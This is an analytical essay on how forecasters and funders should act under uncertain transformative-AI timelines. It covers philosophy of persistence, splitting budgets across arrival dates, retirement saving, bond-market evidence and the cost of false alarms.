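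The 40-year timeline discussed earlier resembles the even delays, because the expected wait shrinks as the years pass. A timeline with an unknown constant rate resembles the mixed delays. So if two people both expected AI in 25 years and it has not arrived after ten, one could reasonably stay in the field while the other leaves.

The comparison is limited because participants learned from dozens of delays in ten minutes, while forecasters cannot observe transformative AI arriving repeatedly. Participants also did nothing useful while they waited, whereas a forecaster's work may be valuable even if transformative AI arrives late.

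### Committing before the evidence is in

In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, Buchak (2017) defends a stronger kind of persistence. On her account, having faith in a claim means taking a risk on it without first looking for more evidence, and carrying on if unfavourable evidence turns up. The claim may be religious, or it may be that a friend can keep a secret or that one will finish graduate school.

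In Buchak's main example, Mary has to choose a business partner. She has known Andy for years and is 90% sure he is honest, but he is under investigation for fraud and the report is due soon. An honest Andy would be worth 9 to her and a dishonest one −1. Bob, the safe choice, is worth 7. Mary thinks there is a 12% chance that the report will find Andy guilty. Because she knows him so well, a guilty finding would lower her confidence that he is honest only to 83%.

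Mary is also risk-averse. Buchak represents this by starting from the worst outcome and giving less than full weight to the chance of anything better. In this example, Mary squares the chance:

Andy now = −1 + 0.90² × 10 = 7.10

Bob = 7.00

Wait for the report, then choose = −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.80² × 2 = 7.05

In the last line, 92% is her chance of ending up with at least 7, and 80% is her chance of ending up with 9. Choosing Andy now is slightly better than waiting, even though the report is free, because a guilty finding would lower his value to her to 5.9 and she would switch to Bob, although Andy would still probably be innocent.

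Faith of this kind is rational under three conditions. Mary must already be fairly confident, any unfavourable evidence must be likely to be inconclusive, and she must either stand to lose something by waiting or be risk-averse. Buchak still thinks Mary should break the commitment if she gets conclusive evidence of fraud, and that she may have reason to if she learns something she had not expected to learn.

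The example depends heavily on the squaring. By ordinary expected value, Andy is worth 8 before the report and 7.3 after a guilty verdict, so Mary would choose him either way and would lose nothing by reading the report. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that evidence gathered without loss never makes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility worse off on average. In the earlier *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012), Buchak argues that faith can still be rational on the ordinary theory if gathering evidence or postponing the decision involves a significant loss. Anyone who thinks Mary's kind of risk aversion is irrational should therefore accept faith only in those cases.

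A person who keeps faith after bad news also acts against her own current judgment. Buchak accepts this but argues that it is hard to avoid in long, risky projects. Over enough years, even someone who is right will meet misleading evidence, and if she always acts on her latest estimate, she is unlikely to finish.

If a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, confirmation may come too late for her to act on it. But most evidence about AI takes little effort to read and arrives while she works. Buchak's argument therefore applies to projects that lose their value if people abandon them halfway, such as building a new research group or a power station for a data centre. It gives her little reason to avoid reading the next critical report. Her commitment is also to a course of action, and her probabilities still change with the evidence, so she can keep her job and publish a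 lower estimate.

### Requiring more evidence before giving up

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) doubt that anyone should shut out evidence in this way. A runner who never enters a race cannot find out what she needs to improve. People also can't foresee everything a long project will demand of them, so they can't weigh all those demands when they commit. Buchak allows a committed person to gather evidence for other purposes, such as improving her technique, but Morton and Paul think that what she learns should also bear on whether she continues.

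Morton and Paul observe that people often abandon hard goals because they lose confidence rather than because they lack willpower. Their example is a doctoral student who gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits weeks for feedback. Each setback is real evidence that she may fail. But if she left whenever another career looked more promising, she would rarely complete anything difficult. They propose that a committed person may require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her estimate of success. They call this the Evidential Threshold account.

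Morton and Paul's account relies on the claim that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. When it does, a person may reason in whichever of the acceptable ways best serves her goals, but she should stop persisting if the evidence against success is compelling. Morton and Paul criticise popular books on grit for implying that optimism is justified whenever it is useful. They also think that people facing poverty or severe discrimination may do better to respond quickly to bad news.

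Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of confidence. If they are right, there is no range to choose from and the account fails. Morton and Paul find that view implausible but do not claim to have refuted it. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the different problem of how a person's reasoning before she commits fits with her reasoning afterwards. A student might learn something that would have kept her from enrolling but isn't enough to make her leave.

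When evidence accumulates slowly, a single quiet year might never meet a committed person's threshold for reconsidering, even if ten such years together should lower her confidence a good deal. She has to apply the threshold to the accumulated evidence, because if she judges each year separately, she will ignore the whole decade.

Even with that correction, the account covers less of an AI forecast than it may seem to, because it concerns a person's chance of succeeding if she keeps trying. A safety researcher can use it to judge whether her method will eventually work, but not whether AGI will arrive by 2030, because her perseverance has little effect on the answer. Engineers trying to build AGI are in between, since their effort affects the date but so does much that they don't control.

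### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is something a person has already spent and can't recover. Charles Laughead was reasoning from sunk costs when he said in 1954 that he could not afford to doubt. His job was gone whether or not the flying saucers came, so losing it was no reason to expect them.

Suppose a researcher has spent eight years on a project that needs two more. Success would be worth 100 to her, she has a 20% chance of it, and the best alternative use of the two years is worth 30. Continuing has an expected value of 20, so she should stop. The eight years she has already spent should affect her decision only if they changed her prospects. If they gave her skills that raise her chance of success to 40%, for example, the expected value of continuing is 40 and she should go on.

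Both kinds of reasoning appear in experiments on waiting. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, mice became more likely to keep waiting the longer they had already waited, even after accounting for the time remaining. The human participants in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* stopped waiting sooner when they were earning at a higher average rate, which is sensible because each second of waiting then meant forgoing more money.

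A few philosophers defend honouring sunk costs. Buchak cites Thomas Kelly, who argues that finishing a project can be worthwhile partly because it keeps past efforts from having been in vain. This can give a person who cares about it a reason to carry on, but it doesn't make success more likely.

One test is whether a newcomer with the same skills and contacts but no history in the field would take the job today. If so, the person who already has it is probably not staying because of sunk costs. If not, a defence like Buchak's may still apply, but only if the person foresaw this sort of evidence when she committed and decided then to work through it. It does not apply to someone who discovers only afterwards that no amount of bad news would have made her leave.

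### Neural networks before 2012

People with unpopular views about AI often compare themselves with the researchers who kept working on neural networks when few others believed in them. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks cannot perform some elementary tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two switches is on. Many people took this as evidence against the whole approach, and funding became scarce. Interest revived in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s, when rival methods often worked as well with less effort. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others carried on. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few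 years most of the field had adopted neural networks.

These researchers lacked confirmation that neural networks would work on large problems, but they had a good deal of other evidence. Brains showed that networks of simple units could support intelligence. The 1969 proof applied only to networks without intermediate layers, and in 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks that had them. By the late 1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques, including, by his estimate, more than a tenth of those written in the United States. The sceptics had evidence too, because networks with many layers were slow and often failed to train. Morton and Paul would allow a committed person to persist when the evidence is this inconclusive. The researchers also kept testing their networks against rival methods and changed the networks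 when they did worse, so they were not ignoring unfavourable evidence.

Their success does not show that persistence usually succeeds. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. He worked on it until his death in 2023. Cyc found some commercial uses but never produced the broad intelligence he sought. Far fewer people now cite Lenat as a model than cite Hinton, though he was at least as persistent.

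Judging persistence by the neural-network researchers alone would be survivorship bias, since people like Lenat also persisted, without the same success. The neural-network researchers also benefited from developments they didn't cause, notably powerful graphics chips designed for video games and the huge supply of photographs on the internet. A society may do well to have a few people pursue each long shot, although most of them will spend their careers on something that fails.

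### The cost of staying alarmed

Someone who persists because she expects a catastrophe has to live with that expectation. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, the blogger Valentine accepts that AI may be a real danger but argues that people in AI safety have spent about two decades trying to frighten others into action. Fear makes sense for people trapped in a burning house. People whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades are in just as much danger, but nobody can stay alarmed for that long. Unless they have a quick way out, alarm drains the energy they need to solve the problem. Valentine expects burnout to be worse when the danger seems urgent and nothing people do seems to reduce it.

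Valentine's evidence is testimony, with no count of cases and no comparison with other communities. Valentine describes people asking whether there is any point in saving for retirement or whether it is ethical to have children. Valentine also describes frightened people deceiving others about the purpose of their projects, and admits to some first-hand experience of this. Valentine guesses that early childhood trauma may be making the danger look worse than it is, and concedes that this would be hard to rule out.

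Changing dates also affect people emotionally. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines that were lengthening again, unlike from 2020 to 2024. His relief was probably brief, since his dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Forecasters can have a motive to believe that the date has moved later, because that makes them feel better, or that it hasn't, because they have built a career on urgency.

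Nobody seems to have tracked burnout over several years among people who forecast AI catastrophe. The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress, marked by exhaustion, cynicism about one's job and reduced effectiveness. The nearest large survey concerns climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues reported on 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about the climate, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The respondents rated themselves and answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether years of worry wore them down or whether people who were already anxious worried more.

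Short-term stress seems to do less harm to people's judgment about when to quit. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, researchers put some participants under stress during a waiting task like McGuire and Kable's. They still learned to wait longer where patience was rewarded, and the stress had no detectable effect on how long people waited. An experiment that short is weak evidence about the effects of a state of alarm that lasts for years.

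If alarm does exhaust people, whether it is still worthwhile depends on the timeline. Suppose someone who treats AI as an emergency does one and a half years' worth of normal work in each of the first two years, then burns out and does half a year's worth a year after that. She is ahead of a steady colleague until the end of the fourth year. After ten years she has done seven years' worth of work and her colleague has done ten. The same figures would apply to an engineer at an AI company who works through weekends because she expects AGI soon.

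At the end of 2026, the forecaster in the first table gave transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving within four years. On these invented figures, the emergency pace would never put her more than one year's work ahead, but would leave her seven and a half years behind if AI took until 2045.

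## Dividing effort and money across possible dates

How hard to work and what to work on both depend on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who plans around a single expected date can easily choose the wrong things to work on.

### Two projects and one budget

Suppose a funder has to choose between two projects. A quick one, such as testing the safeguards on today's AI systems, yields 2 units of benefit if transformative AI arrives before 2032 and nothing otherwise. A slow one, such as training new researchers, yields 1 unit if transformative AI arrives in 2032 or later and nothing otherwise. If the funder gives early arrival a 30% chance, the quick project yields 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average and the slow one yields 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the slow project is the better choice. If p is the chance of early arrival, the two projects break even when 2p = 1 − p, or p = 1/3.

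Now suppose the funder gives early arrival a 40% chance. The quick project then has an expected value of 0.8 and the slow one 0.6, so the quick project is the better choice. A funder who planned around the median date, which is still 2032 or later, would choose the slow project, because the median shows which period is more likely but not how much good the money does in each.

The forecaster in the first table gave a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, so at the end of 2026 she should back the quick project, which has an expected benefit of 1.1 against 0.45 for the slow one. If 2027 and 2028 pass without transformative AI, her chance of arrival before 2032 falls to 20 in 65, or 31%. The slow project then has a slightly higher expected benefit, provided that the benefits are the same for someone starting two years later.

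So far all the money has gone to one project. Usually the first grants in a field achieve more than the last, because funders pay for the best ideas first. Suppose that each project's benefit grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money buys half the benefit. If the quick project gets a share x:

average benefit = p × 2√x + (1 − p) × √(1 − x)

This is highest when an extra dollar would add the same amount to either project. That happens when x/(1 − x) equals the square of 2p/(1 − p).

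| Chance that AI arrives before 2032 | All money to the quick project | All money to the slow project | Best share for the quick project | Benefit of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 42% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 64% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 1.10 | 0.45 | 86% | 1.19 |

At a probability of 30%, the best split is worth 0.92, about a third more than putting everything into the slow project. An even split is worth almost the same as the best split, so a funder who divides the money loses little if their probability estimate is slightly wrong.

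The argument for a mixture applies more to a whole field than to one person. A researcher who splits each week evenly between the two projects may do neither well. She will usually do better to find out which kind of work the field is short of and do that full time. An AI company deciding how much computing capacity to build for a boom that may come in 2028 or in 2040 has to make the same calculation as the funder.

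### Broad timelines and early ones

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years, and the experts' own forecasts are also wide. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range was from three to a hundred years away. He calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave top-expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. On that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term because it was the most likely would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

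If transformative AI arrived late, the political and economic situation would also be different. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. Plans that depend on who holds power today would be much less useful, but slow projects, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate or building an organisation, would have had time to produce results.

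Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival. These figures depend on his timeline. For someone who gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving before 2028, as some forecasters roughly did by late 2026, a book that takes five years to have an effect loses more than half its value.

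Ord thought governments and universities should do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but suspected that people already working on AI risk had gone beyond hedging against early arrival and were betting on it.

One reader replied that most people in the field should still concentrate on short timelines, because work does more good there. Few people are working on the problem now, so each one matters more, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. The reader also thought early arrival was more dangerous, which makes work to reduce the danger more valuable. Finally, the reader expected work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late arrival tended to be less useful if AI came early.

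Most of this can be added to the funder's example. The break-even chance falls from one in three to one in five if the quick project yields 4 units instead of 2, or if it still yields 2 but keeps half a unit of value when AI arrives late. In either case, a funder who gives early arrival a 30% chance should now prefer the quick project. So two people who agree about the dates can still disagree about what to fund if they estimate the projects' yields differently.

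The claim about danger is the weakest of the reader's reasons. Work may do little good in a very dangerous situation because it may have little chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a year's work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 94% if AI comes early, and from 30% to 25% if it comes late. The early case is more dangerous, but the work does five times as much good in the late one. Another reader made the related point that the less time is left, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment, and the stronger the case for trying to delay AI instead.

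### Policies for any date

The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite halt to the most advanced AI development, argues that people in the field spend too much time on when transformative AI will arrive. She thinks the danger has been too great and too close for years, and that a pause is worth demanding whether AI would otherwise arrive in two years or twenty. She says people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 and lose months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse. In her view, they treat the median forecast as a deadline, although a project does some good before it is finished and may have many years left after that date.

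Her last point follows from the arithmetic above. In the example, a third project that yields 0.8 units whenever AI arrives beats both the quick and the slow project at a 30% chance of early arrival. But it is the best choice only while that chance is between 20% and 40%. Outside that range, either the quick or the slow project does better, so the date still matters when choosing between a policy that is fairly good in every case and one that is excellent in some.

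A policy that doesn't depend on the date can still depend on other assumptions. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous would see a pause as harmful at any date, since it would delay new medicines and higher incomes. A critic of the PauseAI view also replied that evidence-based forecasts have persuaded officials who would otherwise have focused on something else. Even a campaigner whose demands would be the same at any date may therefore need a credible timeline to get officials to listen.

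### Careers, pensions and children

Most public evidence on how timelines affect people's lives comes from individual stories. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, an online discussion, one participant's AI timeline shortened by about twenty years within a few months. That person moved into AI work and gave only to charities that reduce existential risk. They kept saving for retirement, but spent more freely and held more parties. Another participant was spending two thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child lived in Boston. He wrote that with the thirty-year timeline he held in 2019, he would probably have been looking to settle in Boston.

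Retirement saving comes up often because it pays off so late. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher in his late twenties, was not paying into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, because he wanted money he could get quickly in a disaster. Another discussion is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A reply pointed out that retirement accounts have advantages even for people with short timelines, such as protection from creditors after a lost lawsuit. Some American accounts also let savers withdraw what they have paid in at any time, which addresses part of Hendrycks's concern.

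The closest thing to a survey is a newsletter poll. After Elon Musk said that saving for retirement would become irrelevant if his predictions about AI came true, Business Insider asked readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, about 200 replied, and roughly 94% said they would keep saving. The respondents were self-selected, and nobody checked whether they did keep saving.

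Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes multiplying what you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. The forecaster in the first table gives a 15% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2045. If she plans to retire then, she should save 15% of her usual amount under this rule.

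The rule probably recommends saving too little, because the first dollars matter most to a retired person who has little else. Economists often assume that doubling what someone spends makes an extra dollar a quarter as valuable to her. On that assumption, and ignoring interest, she should plan to spend 39% (√0.15) as much in her first year of retirement as she spends now, which takes well over 15% of normal saving. The rule also treats savings as worthless once AI arrives. They would be worthless after human extinction, but they might matter more than they do now if AI replaced most workers and made property owners rich. Someone who keeps a pension may therefore still expect AI within ten years and want insurance against being wrong.

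There appear to be no surveys of how timelines affect decisions about children or how fast funders of AI safety spend, only stories like those of the people Valentine described, who wondered whether having children was still ethical. But a funder can calculate what a timeline implies for its spending. Suppose a foundation's unspent money earns 5% a year but becomes useless for preventing harm once AI arrives. At a 2% yearly chance of arrival, holding $100 for a year leaves an average of $103 of useful money, so there is no hurry to spend it. On the first table's timeline, holding $100 through 2027 and 2028 leaves an average of only $72. The foundation should then wait only if it expects to find much better uses for the money by the end of 2028, or if rapid AI progress would make its investments grow far faster than 5%.

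These commitments differ in how much someone can undo if the date moves later.

| Choice made because AI may come soon | Position if AI comes late |
|---|---|
| Moving to another city | She can move back, but has lost the time away from family |
| Changing career | She can often return, probably to a less senior job |
| Stopping pension payments | She can restart, but must save more each year |
| Spending savings or an endowment | She cannot recover the money |
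| Putting off having children | She can change her mind only while she is still able to have them |

The cost of a pause in saving is easy to underestimate. Suppose someone plans to save the same amount each year for 40 years and earns 5% above inflation. If she skips the first five years, she retires with a quarter less money, and to make up the difference she has to save a third more in each of the remaining 35. Having a child and missing the chance to have one are both irreversible, so a person unsure about AI timelines has no neutral option there. With most other choices, she can keep some room to change course, for example by taking leave from a job instead of resigning.

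### The offer to Harold Camping's followers

People may say they expect the world to change without quite believing it. Economists have tested this most directly with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California. He announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and leave everyone else to five months of horror before destroying the world. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date.

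Anyone who believed Camping expected to have no use for money after 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used this to measure belief. In the two weeks before the date, they stood outside Camping's Bible study and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Christ's return but set no date.

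Each participant looked at a sheet showing 50 balls, each marked with an amount between $1 and $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If they counted, someone drew a ball from a bag. If she had circled the amount on that ball, she received a post-dated cheque for it. Otherwise, she received a cheque for $5. It was in her interest to answer truthfully, because her answers affected only whether she would accept the amount on the ball, not the amount itself.

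The 29 Adventists typically wanted at least $7 to wait instead of taking $5 immediately, which is ordinary impatience. Nearly all of the 23 Camping followers preferred the immediate $5 to any later amount on offer, and the lowest later amount anyone would accept was $200. If the followers were otherwise as impatient as the Adventists, someone who would wait only for $500 must have thought there was at most a 7 in 500 chance that money would still be useful, and so been at least 98.6% confident in the prophecy.

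The followers made their choices in private, so they were not just trying to look committed to others. They also did not hedge more when their choices had a 50% chance of counting than when the chance was 6%. But the sample was small, and about half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some people refused because the study seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may have been missing. The $500 limit also leaves open whether a much larger sum would have changed the followers' choices.

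The followers were sincere, but they were slow to accept that the prediction had failed. Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 messages from an online forum devoted to the prophecy. As the predicted hour passed, members proposed new times, usually within a day, and when each one passed, they proposed another. This continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had occurred, an example of the spiritualization that Melton described.

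The same test would reveal very little about most people who forecast AI. Someone who gives a 2% chance that money will become worthless in the coming year would want about one cent more than an Adventist to wait four weeks. A longer wait would reveal more. If the forecaster in the first table thought AI would make money worthless, she should demand 2.2 times as much as other people to wait until the end of 2031. But she may think that AI will make money more useful, or be unsure, and then we couldn't infer her timeline from her answer. Bets between named opponents have a similar problem.

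### What interest rates imply

Bond markets offer a version of this test on a much larger scale. A bond buyer gives up money today for money later, often decades later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

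Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer more. In a standard simple model:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

With impatience at 1%, an aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as world economic growth above 30% a year. Growth of 30% would raise the rate to 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but extinction had a 10% chance each year, the rate would be 13%.

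They tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The bond records cover only a few decades, so these 10- to 20-year periods overlap heavily, and no country in the records has grown at anything like 30% a year.

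In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They preferred bonds to share prices as a guide because AI could raise or lower share prices. Higher profits would raise them, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make the shares worthless.

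This evidence is stronger against a confident timeline than against a tentative one. If there is a chance q that money will be worthless by the time a bond pays out in h years, the bond's yearly return has to rise by a factor of about (1/(1 − q))^(1/h). The forecaster in the first table gives an 85% chance of arrival by the end of 2045, and still 85% by the end of 2046, when a 20-year bond bought at the end of 2026 would pay out. If she thought AI would make money worthless, the factor would be (1/0.15)^(1/20), or about 1.10, so she should want about ten percentage points more a year. A rise of that size would be obvious. But a 10% chance over 30 years adds only about a third of a point a year, which other influences on interest rates could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole did not confidently expect AI to transform or end the world soon, but poor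 evidence that they thought it had no chance of doing so.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates respond to wars, inflation and government borrowing as well as to AI, so their level is hard to interpret. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead studied how US government bond yields changed when AI companies released new models. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of their study, they found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024.

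The expanded version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had tried some of the models early. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the Metaculus median date for general AI had moved earlier. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant.

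To see whether chance could explain the result, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time with 30 days. A second test, which allowed for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15%. The pattern is probably real, but these tests don't rule out chance.

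The fall in yields is also surprising, because yields should have risen if investors had concluded from the new models that explosive growth or extinction was closer. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered either the consumption growth that investors expected, by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, by about 0.1 points. Bond prices cannot show which extreme outcome investors had in mind, because money would be useless both after extinction and in an abundance so great that everyone could have whatever they wanted.

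Other explanations do not require investors to have become more pessimistic about growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that good news about AI makes government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for it. Yields fell by a small fraction of that around AI releases, so even a slight rise in expected growth could explain the falls. However, the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study found that yields on company bonds also fell, which safer government finances do not directly explain. Another possibility is that AI enriches people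 who already save a large part of their income, and that they put some of their gains into safe bonds.

The result may also depend on which models one counts, though this is unsettled. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that including these releases makes the overall effect hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results change little when they add releases by Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for open-weight models.

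Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to reading beliefs from interest rates, which is that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth brings. If growth gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in 2045 would be worth less to them than a dollar today. But if it brought something new, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford it. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods, but nobody knows which goods transformative AI would bring.

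People may not respond to the risk of extinction as the theory assumes, either. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die by 2040 still has a 70% chance of needing money in 2041. She may plan mostly for survival because her savings matter only if she survives. More generally, investors seldom trade strongly on their stated beliefs. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) attributes this finding to Giglio and colleagues and lists trading costs, procrastination, lack of confidence and inattention as possible reasons.

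Even an investor who is sure that AI will cause explosive growth by 2035, and that interest rates are far too low, would find it hard to move the market. She can borrow at today's rates or bet that bond prices will fall, but she may have to pay for that position for years before other investors agree with her. If she expects extinction, she benefits only if they change their minds early enough for her to spend the profit. The people with the most extreme timelines therefore have little reason to trade on them, and bond prices mostly reflect everyone else's views.

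## What missed dates and false alarms cost in credibility

Someone who can't profit from an unusual timeline can still use it to warn other people, if they trust her. Critics often say that AI forecasters are losing that trust through missed dates and needless warnings. Whether this is true depends partly on how often a good forecaster should expect to give a false alarm, meaning a warning that isn't followed by a harmful event.

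### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. If the disaster has a chance p of happening, the precaution saves 50p on average, so it is worth taking whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. In general, a warning is worth giving when:

chance of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. If the loss has a 2% chance of happening, 49 of every 50 warnings are false alarms. The 50 precautions cost 50 in total and prevent one loss of 50, so they break even. At 4%, 24 of every 25 warnings are still false alarms, but the precautions save twice what they cost. Someone who issues warnings at these probabilities will usually look wrong, even if her probabilities are correct.

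Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to wolves on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The boy in the fable lied, but Grace notes that people now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that turns out to be false. When people ask her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, she is tempted to say she doesn't remember anyone doing so. She thinks this concedes too much, because it accepts that even one failed warning would be shameful. People who believe that will hold back their only warning until the danger is obvious to everyone.

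Grace sees the opposite difficulty, that someone who warns only of unlikely events can always claim never to have called them likely. She proposes scoring a forecaster's whole record. Suppose a forecaster gives each new danger a 2% chance of becoming a disaster, a critic gives each one 0.1%, and a listener thinks the two equally likely to be right. After one danger passes harmlessly, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 49.5%. After fifty pass harmlessly, it should be 28%. If one of the fifty becomes a disaster, the listener's confidence should instead rise to 89%.

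The rule is harder to apply to AI than to wolves. People disagree about the cost of precautions, since slower AI development might delay new medicines. A loss as large as human extinction also makes the threshold so low that almost any warning would pass. The rule also assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles.

False alarms may also make people less willing to respond to the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Each false alarm then does extra harm. If that harm is equal to the cost of the precaution, the threshold in the example rises from 1/50 to 2/51, about 4%. If it is five times that cost, the threshold rises to 6/55, about 11%. Most warnings at the threshold would still be false alarms, but a sensible forecaster would give far fewer warnings. How many fewer depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect.

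### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the false-alarm effect by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one experiment the warning came in three stages over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any moment before the shock. Most who did so acted as soon as the first stage began. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) covers how people reacted to different probabilities of a shock, to differently paced warnings and to explanations of why an earlier alarm had been false. Breznitz considered the effect fairly strong and reliable. But volunteers know that an experimenter decides whether the shock will come, so they may learn more from a cancelled threat than a coastal resident does from a hurricane that turns away.

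LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used a task closer to real warnings. Each of 388 students played a manager who had to decide, on 60 winter nights, whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the rule above, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting.

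| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Obeying the aid that followed the rule cost the least, although 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. The students trusted the aid modestly more when it gave fewer false alarms. Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 6, rose from 2.3 for the most alarmist version to 2.8 for the least. The students didn't obey the aid they trusted most, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of students who never saw the advice.

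LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, conclude from this experiment that slightly lowering the false-alarm rate does not significantly improve compliance or decisions. Stating the chance of a freeze beside the advice improved both. Another experiment with the same kind of choice found that instructions to act without a probability were especially vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, because they sounded more certain than they were. Combining the instruction with a probability kept most of the advantages of each.

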